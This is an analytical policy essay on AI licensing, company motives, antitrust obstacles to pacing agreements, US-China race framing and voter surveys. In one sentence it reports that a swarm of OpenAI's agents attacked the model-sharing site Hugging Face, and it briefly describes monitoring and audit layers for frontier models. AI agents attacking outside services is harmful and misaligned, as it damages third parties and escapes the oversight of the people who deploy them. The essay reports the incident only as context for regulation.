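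A company may instead want to exclude competitors through a rule that newcomers and open-weight developers can't afford or can't meet. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A company gains from an expense it also has to pay if the expense hurts its competitors more. Or it may want to avoid delay, in which case it will resist any rule that holds up the release of a finished model.

Exclusion is closely related to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. After the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory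 Capture* (2026), an opinion article, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

Motives can also be mixed. The economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that in AI the same person plays both roles.

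| What the company mainly wants | What it should support | What it should oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Rules with real penalties that cover every serious rival, even if they cause delay | Voluntary promises, and exemptions for close rivals |
| Exclusion | Expensive duties that also cover small and open-weight developers, with quick approval for those who can pay | Exemptions for small developers, and public funding for tests |
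| No delay | Voluntary standards and disclosure | Waiting periods, and any official power to refuse |

### A fixed cost for a large and a small developer

Suppose a licence costs every developer $25 million a year, the amount Scott Alexander allowed for a company's safety tests. For a large developer with sales of $10 billion a year, that is 0.25 percent of sales. For a small one with sales of $50 million and a profit of $10 million, it is 50 percent of sales and turns the profit into a loss of $15 million. The small developer closes unless investors cover the loss.

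If $30 million of its sales then go to the large developer, and half of that is profit, the licence costs the large developer only $10 million overall. The large developer can recover that $10 million by raising its prices by 0.1 percent, provided that its customers stay. Any further price rise is a net gain from the licence.

Delay, by contrast, costs the large developer more than the small one. If the large developer's new model would bring in $3 billion a year, a 30-day wait costs it about $247 million in sales, roughly ten times the cost of the licence. A small developer whose new model would earn $20 million a year loses about $1.6 million. A large company that wanted to exclude rivals would therefore ask for a lot of expensive testing and a very short wait. One that asks for a long wait probably has another aim, unless it expects the wait to hurt a competitor more.

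The example depends on the small developer needing a licence. A threshold based on revenue or computation would exempt it, and if the government paid for the tests, the developer would survive even without an exemption. Another $25 million keeps almost nobody out at the frontier, where the next training runs may cost $25 billion or more.

Compliance could cost much more, though. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an outside evaluator. That $200 million a year is still less than 1 percent of a $25 billion training run, but it is four times the small developer's sales. For open-weight developers, the wording of the rule may matter more than the cost. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw their models would rule out publishing weights, because nobody can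 recall copies that others have downloaded.

### Altman's licensing agency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take those licences away. He said new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects.

Senator Dick Durbin said at the hearing that he couldn't recall large companies pleading with Congress to regulate them. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted licensing to protect its lead. Its GPT-4 was the best model available, so under a capability threshold, the next company to need a licence would have been whichever was about to catch up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later accused OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta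 had its own interest in the outcome because it published open-weight models. IBM, which was not competing to build the largest models, told the same hearing that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and did not need a new agency.

The threshold is evidence against the simplest charge of capture, because a start-up with $50 million in sales would not have needed a licence. OpenAI may still have wanted to hold back the two or three companies just behind it. But a company seeking parity would have proposed the same threshold, since those rivals were also the most likely to pressure it to cut corners.

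OpenAI's later conduct fits a wish to avoid delay better than it fits either of the other motives. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have bound OpenAI's main American rivals too, and it did not require developers to get official permission before releasing a model. OpenAI objected that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic obtained amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, supported the bill.

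### OpenAI's turn to voluntary rules

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the coming AI Action Plan. It warned that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, citing DeepSeek as evidence. It asked for relief from state AI laws and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government on security. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

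This was nearly the reverse of what he had asked for in 2023. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) contrasts OpenAI's new preference for voluntary federal requirements with the industry's insistence in 2023 that it was "pro-regulation".

OpenAI may have changed its position because an American licence would no longer have bound all its main competitors. In 2023 the competitors that worried it were mostly American, so a licence would have covered them, but it would not have covered DeepSeek. Chinese competition cannot be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI had come out against SB 1047 five months before DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. The new administration was also hostile to AI regulation, so a company had little to gain from asking it for a licensing agency. OpenAI still saw a use for rules that would keep a competitor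 out, since its submission also suggested restrictions on Chinese models.

Companies can also avoid delay, according to Brennan and colleagues, by supporting a weak rule before a legislature can pass a strong one. When several American cities and states were considering bans on facial recognition, Washington state passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits instead of a ban on police use. In 2025 Brennan and colleagues feared that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was preparing the way for a similar law, a federal transparency requirement that would stop states from going further.

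### The calls for a slower pace

In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed something much closer to a licence. A qualified third party would have to test models above a computation threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

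By then staff at the AI companies were also raising the problem of competition. In July more than 1,000 of them, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. The statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the lawsuit that followed, which Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* quotes.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the industry had to slow down. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei's plan had three parts:

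- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to make its rivals do the same.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

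Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

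Il Foglio overstates the case when it calls the evaluators a textbook example of raising rivals' costs. It argues that a burden Anthropic accepts alone becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone, but an equal burden would only restore parity by removing a disadvantage that Anthropic had taken on voluntarily. Anthropic would gain an advantage only if rivals found evaluators harder to afford or accommodate.

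But equal rules favour the company in front. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rule that forces every team to be fully safe lets the most capable team win. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A leading company would therefore propose much the same rules whether it sincerely wanted equal treatment or wanted to stay ahead.

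Support from a company that is behind is more informative, since rules that apply equally to every company help to keep it behind. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in September 2026, so Altman's agreement is harder to explain as an attempt to protect a lead. But OpenAI had another reason to welcome stricter rules for the whole industry, because the worst incident so far had involved its agents. Musk's version would suit a company that is behind, which could keep catching up in the laboratory while the leader held back its best products.

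### The accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a public commitment with no government enforcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

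Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're really going to be policing each other". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and AMD were among the executives who attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

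The newsletter aicentral, in *Incumbent Advantage*, observes that the accord asks for less than the signatories had publicly demanded that month, and that all the frontier laboratories already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. It sees the main benefit to the signatories in a line suggesting that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. The law would then follow rules the signatories had written and already met, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to set up the same safety measures from scratch.

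That could happen, but signing is weak evidence that the companies planned it. The president wanted a voluntary agreement, and a company that preferred a binding law could sign it without giving up anything. Meta signed too, although Townhall considers it the competitor most exposed to a licensing regime because of its open models. The companies' later actions are better evidence. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) returned to legislation and proposed testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary of the plan, the government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. A company satisfied with voluntary rules is unlikely to have asked for such powers.

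### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Instead of relying on a law, the leading developers could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and companies that agree to produce less or to improve their products more slowly may violate it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the statutory protection for joint research only partly covers such agreements.

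A good purpose is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that it was for Congress to decide whether competition in an industry was too dangerous.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Proving an agreement may be difficult, because companies can announce similar views without agreeing on anything, and since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs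 to allege more than parallel conduct. Musk's comment that research was unlikely to slow also helps the defence.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to the companies making a joint private decision to slow down. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they have no objection to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

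Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but did not think companies had to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Townhall reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao call the waiver request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

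Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of current and former antitrust officials, who mostly agree that an exemption is unnecessary. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern.

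These answers are less conclusive than they seem. Two developers that warn each other about a way to break their models' safeguards are sharing technical information, and a 2014 federal policy statement treats comparable exchanges about cyberattacks as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a promise not to train a larger model before June is an agreement on output, and Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements on pace, capabilities or release dates. Altman can therefore be right that much safety work may begin at once, while Amodei is also right that limiting the rate of progress needs the government's help.

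The companies also lack general guidance. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and that its successor had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department can tell a company in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, but that assurance would not stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. Only Congress could fully protect an agreement on pace, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from members of Congress, regulators and some smaller technology companies.

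### What a public licence would add

A licensing law would avoid the antitrust problem. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring with each other, and since a Supreme Court decision in 1961 they have been largely free to campaign together for a law, even one that would harm their competitors. They can therefore lawfully seek a common pace through a public licence. But they can also jointly ask Congress for a licence designed to keep others out, so antitrust law gives little protection against capture.

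A law could also bind unwilling companies. Amodei makes this argument in a passage quoted by The American Conservative, where he calls regulating all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. A law can also carry penalties that outweigh the gain from cutting corners, whereas the accord has none. Karpf similarly argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank, in response to Amodei's comparison of AI evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks.

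Within a day, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give evaluators full employee-like access, which supports Amodei's theory that a responsible company can pull others along in what he calls a race to the top. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that neither company has delivered that access, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. A legal duty with confidentiality rules could require access that companies hesitate to grant voluntarily.

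A licence that covered only release would let every company keep racing in private, which is roughly what Musk expects to happen. Limiting the pace would require control over training and internal use, and officials would need a way to measure how fast AI was improving itself. The New Indian Express compares this with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building might be able to tell the difference, so limiting the pace probably depends on having them there first.

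An American licence would still not bind Chinese developers. Passing one also takes time, so Amodei wants voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### What conduct would separate the motives

Public statements are poor evidence of a company's motives, because a call for restraint commits it to very little. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and by July he had launched xAI. Motives can be unclear even when a proposal would burden the company that makes it. Mandatory audits protect the public if the evaluators are independent, but they shut out competitors if the evaluators favour the incumbent. Critics of Amodei's plan point to financial and family ties between Anthropic's circle and the funders of METR, the evaluator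 he named. Those ties are a reason to let several accredited evaluators compete and have the regulator assign them. They don't establish why Amodei named METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident and was an obvious candidate anyway.

The details of a proposal are more useful for judging a company's motives. Townhall argued in September that Amodei's silence on product liability revealed his, because large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. In November Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go beyond a federal law. Both positions would burden Anthropic, and both contradict what Brennan and colleagues predicted, which was that he would favour a weak federal standard that displaced state laws. Anthropic also supported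 California's SB 53, a transparency law whose heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas a company trying to exclude start-ups would have wanted the same duties to apply to them.

Sacrifices that a company makes alone are even better evidence, because they don't give it an advantage by binding others. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks is worth about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index. Zee News' *It can take over the internet* reports that Altman told Fortune OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the safety situation made it an "ill-advised moment". Anthropic went ahead with its own share listing, and Karpf criticises Amodei for this. Both delays have other possible explanations. A training run may be late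 because the chips or the data are not ready, and a company whose agents have just attacked another business might postpone a listing because it fears a low share price. Embedded evaluators could confirm the reason for a training delay, if their contracts let them publish it.

Lobbying on an actual licensing bill would be the most direct test of a company's motives. A company that wanted parity with its rivals would fight for penalties and accept public funding of tests for smaller developers. One that wanted to exclude rivals would try to lower the threshold for needing a licence, and one that wanted to avoid delay would try to remove the regulator's power to refuse. American lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but companies do not have to disclose which side they took.

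## Where the race argument comes from and whether voters accept it

Lobbying reports don't show which side a company took, but executives and politicians have talked about China in public for years. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest that one side will win and the other will lose. Several researchers have traced who uses this framing and what those people want, and pollsters have asked Americans whether they would give up safety rules for a lead in AI.

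### From talking point to government policy

The race argument is usually dated to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. People in American technology and defence noticed the plan at once, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article draws on a forthcoming paper by its author and three colleagues about how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote its policies. It compares what companies said in advertisements, testimony and policy submissions with what they stood to gain.

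Some early uses of the race argument came from executives whose companies stood to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

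The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a similar history in 2023 as a timeline of statements, reports and bills. It concentrates on privacy and antitrust law, where companies used the argument before anyone proposed licensing AI. A photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook warned that new antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former security officials gave a similar warning in a letter, and Politico found that all 12 signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. At the time, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent.

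AI Now concludes that the race argument went from a sporadic talking point to an institutional position. Its main example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. When it closed, Schmidt and a colleague started a privately funded group with the same goals. But AI Now also records that the argument clearly failed in 2021, when President Biden's order on competition rejected the idea that America should tolerate monopolies at home to resist foreign ones.

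By 2024, opponents of AI safety rules were using the race argument. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, according to Transformer.

Companies and officials have also used the race to support opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI first, whereas David Sacks argued under President Trump that Chinese systems should run on American chips. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes a shift from resisting regulation to seeking subsidies and export controls, and notes that the controls hurt Nvidia and Oracle by closing a large market. Nvidia responded by also invoking the race, saying that America "wins" by sharing its technology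 with the world.

Politicians who frame AI as a race don't necessarily favour light regulation, and they still have to decide whether a licence would help or hurt. Abiri notes that Biden, in his farewell address, insisted that America must lead China in AI but also warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats.

Both histories rely on selected examples. They show that companies used the argument when it suited them, but they don't count the times it failed or compare companies that used it with companies that didn't. Scale AI's chief executive warned a House subcommittee about Chinese military spending, and the company received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, but the Pentagon might have wanted the product anyway.

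### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied one set of hearings more systematically. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes.

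Industry witnesses and senators often expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism". Rijul Gupta, the head of the company Deep Media, urged senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation. William Dally of Nvidia asked them to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

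Leach argues that industry representatives laid out these ideas and senators took them up, which made strict regulation seem impractical or un-American. The quotations don't establish that senators got the ideas from industry witnesses. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons may have got the idea from other executives, from security officials or from the news. Leach also illustrates the themes without counting how often each appeared, so it's hard to tell how much of the 15 hours concerned China. The industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, because Leach gives it as ten of 16 participants, but 21 people testified.

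A bigger problem with using these hearings to explain why Congress has not adopted licensing is that Altman asked for a licensing agency at the first one. Talk of American values and a Chinese threat may have made senators more cautious, but it did not stop licensing from being proposed.

### Sincere believers and a real rival

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, thinks the race to a decisive advantage is a "dangerous fiction". He made the case in the paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* and, with the researcher Kristy Loke, in The Wire China. They find evidence in Chinese policy that most influential advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is imminent and that China's top leaders have not made it a national priority. The government wants to spread AI through the economy, and there is no sign of a large state project to build AGI.

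Transformer adds that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power in one effort. The Chinese developer Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and share listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, though a secret one would not appear in public plans. It is weaker evidence against competition in general. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan promises to explore paths towards it. Chinese developers were also only four to eight months behind, according to most of the 2026 estimates. The argument about licensing depends on whether they would narrow that gap while American models waited for approval, which they could do without a national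 plan for AGI.

Many people who warn about China also seem sincere. The Transformer article accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, points to China's engineers, energy supply, AI companies and a government able to mobilise resources. He sees the contest as one between political systems that restrain power and those that concentrate it. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a middle position. It accepts that Chinese laboratories are close behind and could build a superintelligence soon after an American one, and gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone will win a decisive advantage.

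International relations scholars have a similar dispute about why America took a harder line on Chinese technology. Realists explain it as the inevitable result of China's rise, while Ducci and Lee argue that changes in the dominant narratives shaped it. Both explanations could be partly right, since a growing rival makes narratives about rivalry easier to believe.

A financial interest doesn't show whether someone is sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. He profits if others believe him, but people who bet on a forecast usually believe it themselves. The critics have connections too. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder, once called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped shape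 Biden's chip policy.

### How the framing could make itself true

The earlier example of two states shows how Arbel and Tokson's hyperstition, a belief that makes itself true, could stop both from adopting licensing. If a disaster would cause each state a loss of 100, each adopts licensing only if it thinks the other is at least 79 percent likely to do so.

Suppose the United States and China each see an 85 percent chance that the other will license AI, and each needs at least 79 percent to go ahead with its own licensing. A year of speeches about the race then lowers the American estimate to 75 percent, although nothing in China has changed, and the United States drops its plan. Chinese officials notice, their own estimate falls below 79 percent, and they drop theirs. Their decision makes the politicians' initially false claims about China true.

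There is a little evidence, from one remark reported second-hand, that Chinese officials and experts hear American rhetoric this way. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told a meeting there that the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

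China's AI ambitions also predate most of the American rhetoric. Its plan dates from 2017, and in October 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to "occup[y] the high ground" in core AI technologies, as Abiri notes. Later American actions, especially the chip controls, gave Beijing a stronger reason to compete than any speech did. Separating the effect of the rhetoric from that of the controls would require internal Chinese documents.

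Race framing could also become self-fulfilling by narrowing the choices that politicians consider. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, makes this argument, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. If such attacks stop politicians from proposing talks, nobody finds out whether China would have agreed to anything. But the attacks don't always succeed, and Transformer reports that within about a week of the event, the US and Chinese governments were considering official discussions on AI.

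### Changing a vote or justifying it

A senator who opposes licensing because it expands government, or because donors dislike it, may still cite competition with China because that argument persuades people. A senator who came to oppose licensing out of fear of China would give the same speech. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how each would have voted without the race argument.

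Existing studies address related questions but don't answer this one. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used statistical models of changes over time to test whether how the public discusses AI, in economic, geopolitical or ethical terms, predicts what federal policymakers say later. Public discussion of AI in general did predict policymakers' later attention to it, but of the three frames, only the economic one showed this influence. The method can show which group discusses a subject first, but not why anyone voted as they did.

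Experiments can give better evidence of whether the race argument persuades people, because they assign at random who hears it. Schiff and Schiff (2024) describe one in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*. They worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others ethics, and some told a story while others gave expert information. Legislators engaged with stories as much as with expert information. But engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which a legislator can do without changing position.

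Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, used a design closer to what is needed. He randomly assigned policy research on pending proposals to state legislators, then compared support for those proposals between legislators who got the research and those who didn't. A version for AI would give every office the same briefing on a licensing bill, with a page about China in a random half of the copies. If legislators who got the page voted against the bill more often, the page would be the likely reason.

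Congress is too small for this kind of study to work well. Suppose half of the members would normally support the bill and the page cuts that to 40 percent. A study with the customary 80 percent chance of detecting the drop would need about 770 lawmakers, and Congress has 535. In the Senate alone, the page would have to change about a quarter of the votes for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. State legislatures have enough members, but colleagues talk to each other and vote with their party, which would make the comparison less clear.

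The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised Washington, so a researcher might treat it as a natural experiment and compare lawmakers' positions before and after. However, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the same day, so any change in Republican positions could have been a response to the new president rather than to R1.

A lawmaker's other votes also help show whether China is the reason they oppose licensing. Someone who opposes it for that reason should normally want AI companies to protect their models from Chinese spies, and should have a good reason for any vote to sell China advanced chips. The plainest test would be for a reporter to ask a senator to promise to support a 30-day review if China adopts an equivalent one. A senator who refuses must have another reason for opposing the review, or must doubt that anyone could check what China was doing.

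### What voters say

American surveys on AI leadership and regulation, each run by a different organisation, can look contradictory. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both found that most people want the United States to lead. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters would risk the lead for stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that nearly three times as many voters preferred required government review as preferred voluntary review.

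| Survey | Sample and date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important it is for the US to be the world leader in AI, from 0 to 10 | 72% chose 6 or more; 37% chose 10 |
| Change Research, reported by Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter AI rules, even if they might give China the lead | A majority preferred stricter rules |
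| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

These results are compatible, because RAND and Pew asked how much people value leadership, not what they would give up for it. If the same people had answered the RAND and AI Policy Institute questions, at least 37 percent would have both valued the lead at 6 or more and preferred required review, since the two shares, 72 and 65 percent, add up to 137 percent. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, most wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, and most also wanted stricter rules even if American companies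 became less competitive.

The RAND and Pew results also agree more than the headline figures suggest. Adding Pew's "somewhat" answers brings its total to 77 percent, close to RAND's 72. Pew's distinction still matters for licensing, because the 34 percent who find leadership only somewhat important may not give up much for it.

A question about losing the lead also assumes the voter thinks the United States has one. Only 12 percent of Pew's respondents thought the United States was ahead in AI, while 36 percent thought China was, 18 percent thought they were level and 33 percent weren't sure. Some of the people who told Change Research they would risk the lead may have thought it was already gone. That doesn't explain the March 2025 result, because that question mentioned competitiveness instead of a lead.

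Republicans and Democrats differ more on the importance of American leadership in AI than on formal review before release. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. The AI Policy Institute found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats supported a formal review before release. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing (65 percent to 56 percent) and export controls (72 percent to 61 percent). Swartz found that Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but when the question mentioned losing the lead to China, more Republicans still wanted stricter rules than opposed them.

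The AI Policy Institute favours stricter rules and recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question. In the version closest to licensing, respondents preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach by 68 percent to 20. The institute says its questions named costs such as slower innovation, but it does not list losing to China among them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports that a March 2026 survey also found AI guardrails more popular than leading China in technology. That survey was for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection for artists' copyright.

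None of the four surveys in the table specified how long the delay would be. "Stricter rules" could mean a two-week review or a ten-month one, and people who accept the trade-off in principle might reject the longer wait.

### Experiments with race framing

The best-known experiment on this subject is several years old and did not ask about licensing. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe described it in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone in the experiment read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

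- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase that risk, and people should use AI for the good of all humanity, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking.

All the respondents then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even at the expense of some American advantages. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China did not noticeably change either answer.

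The experiment tested the effect of adding to race framing, since even the people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was beginning. Its results therefore don't show that race framing doesn't work. The Hawking article also warned of war but had no clear effect, which suggests that the speaker or the wording mattered. The difference may also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and if they were independent, the usual statistical test would have about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one effect where none existed.

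The answers suggested that people don't see competition and cooperation as opposites. Agreement with the statement about competition was almost unrelated to agreement with the one about cooperation (correlation −0.05). The closest the experiment came to regulation was the cooperation statement's mention of common safety standards as one example.

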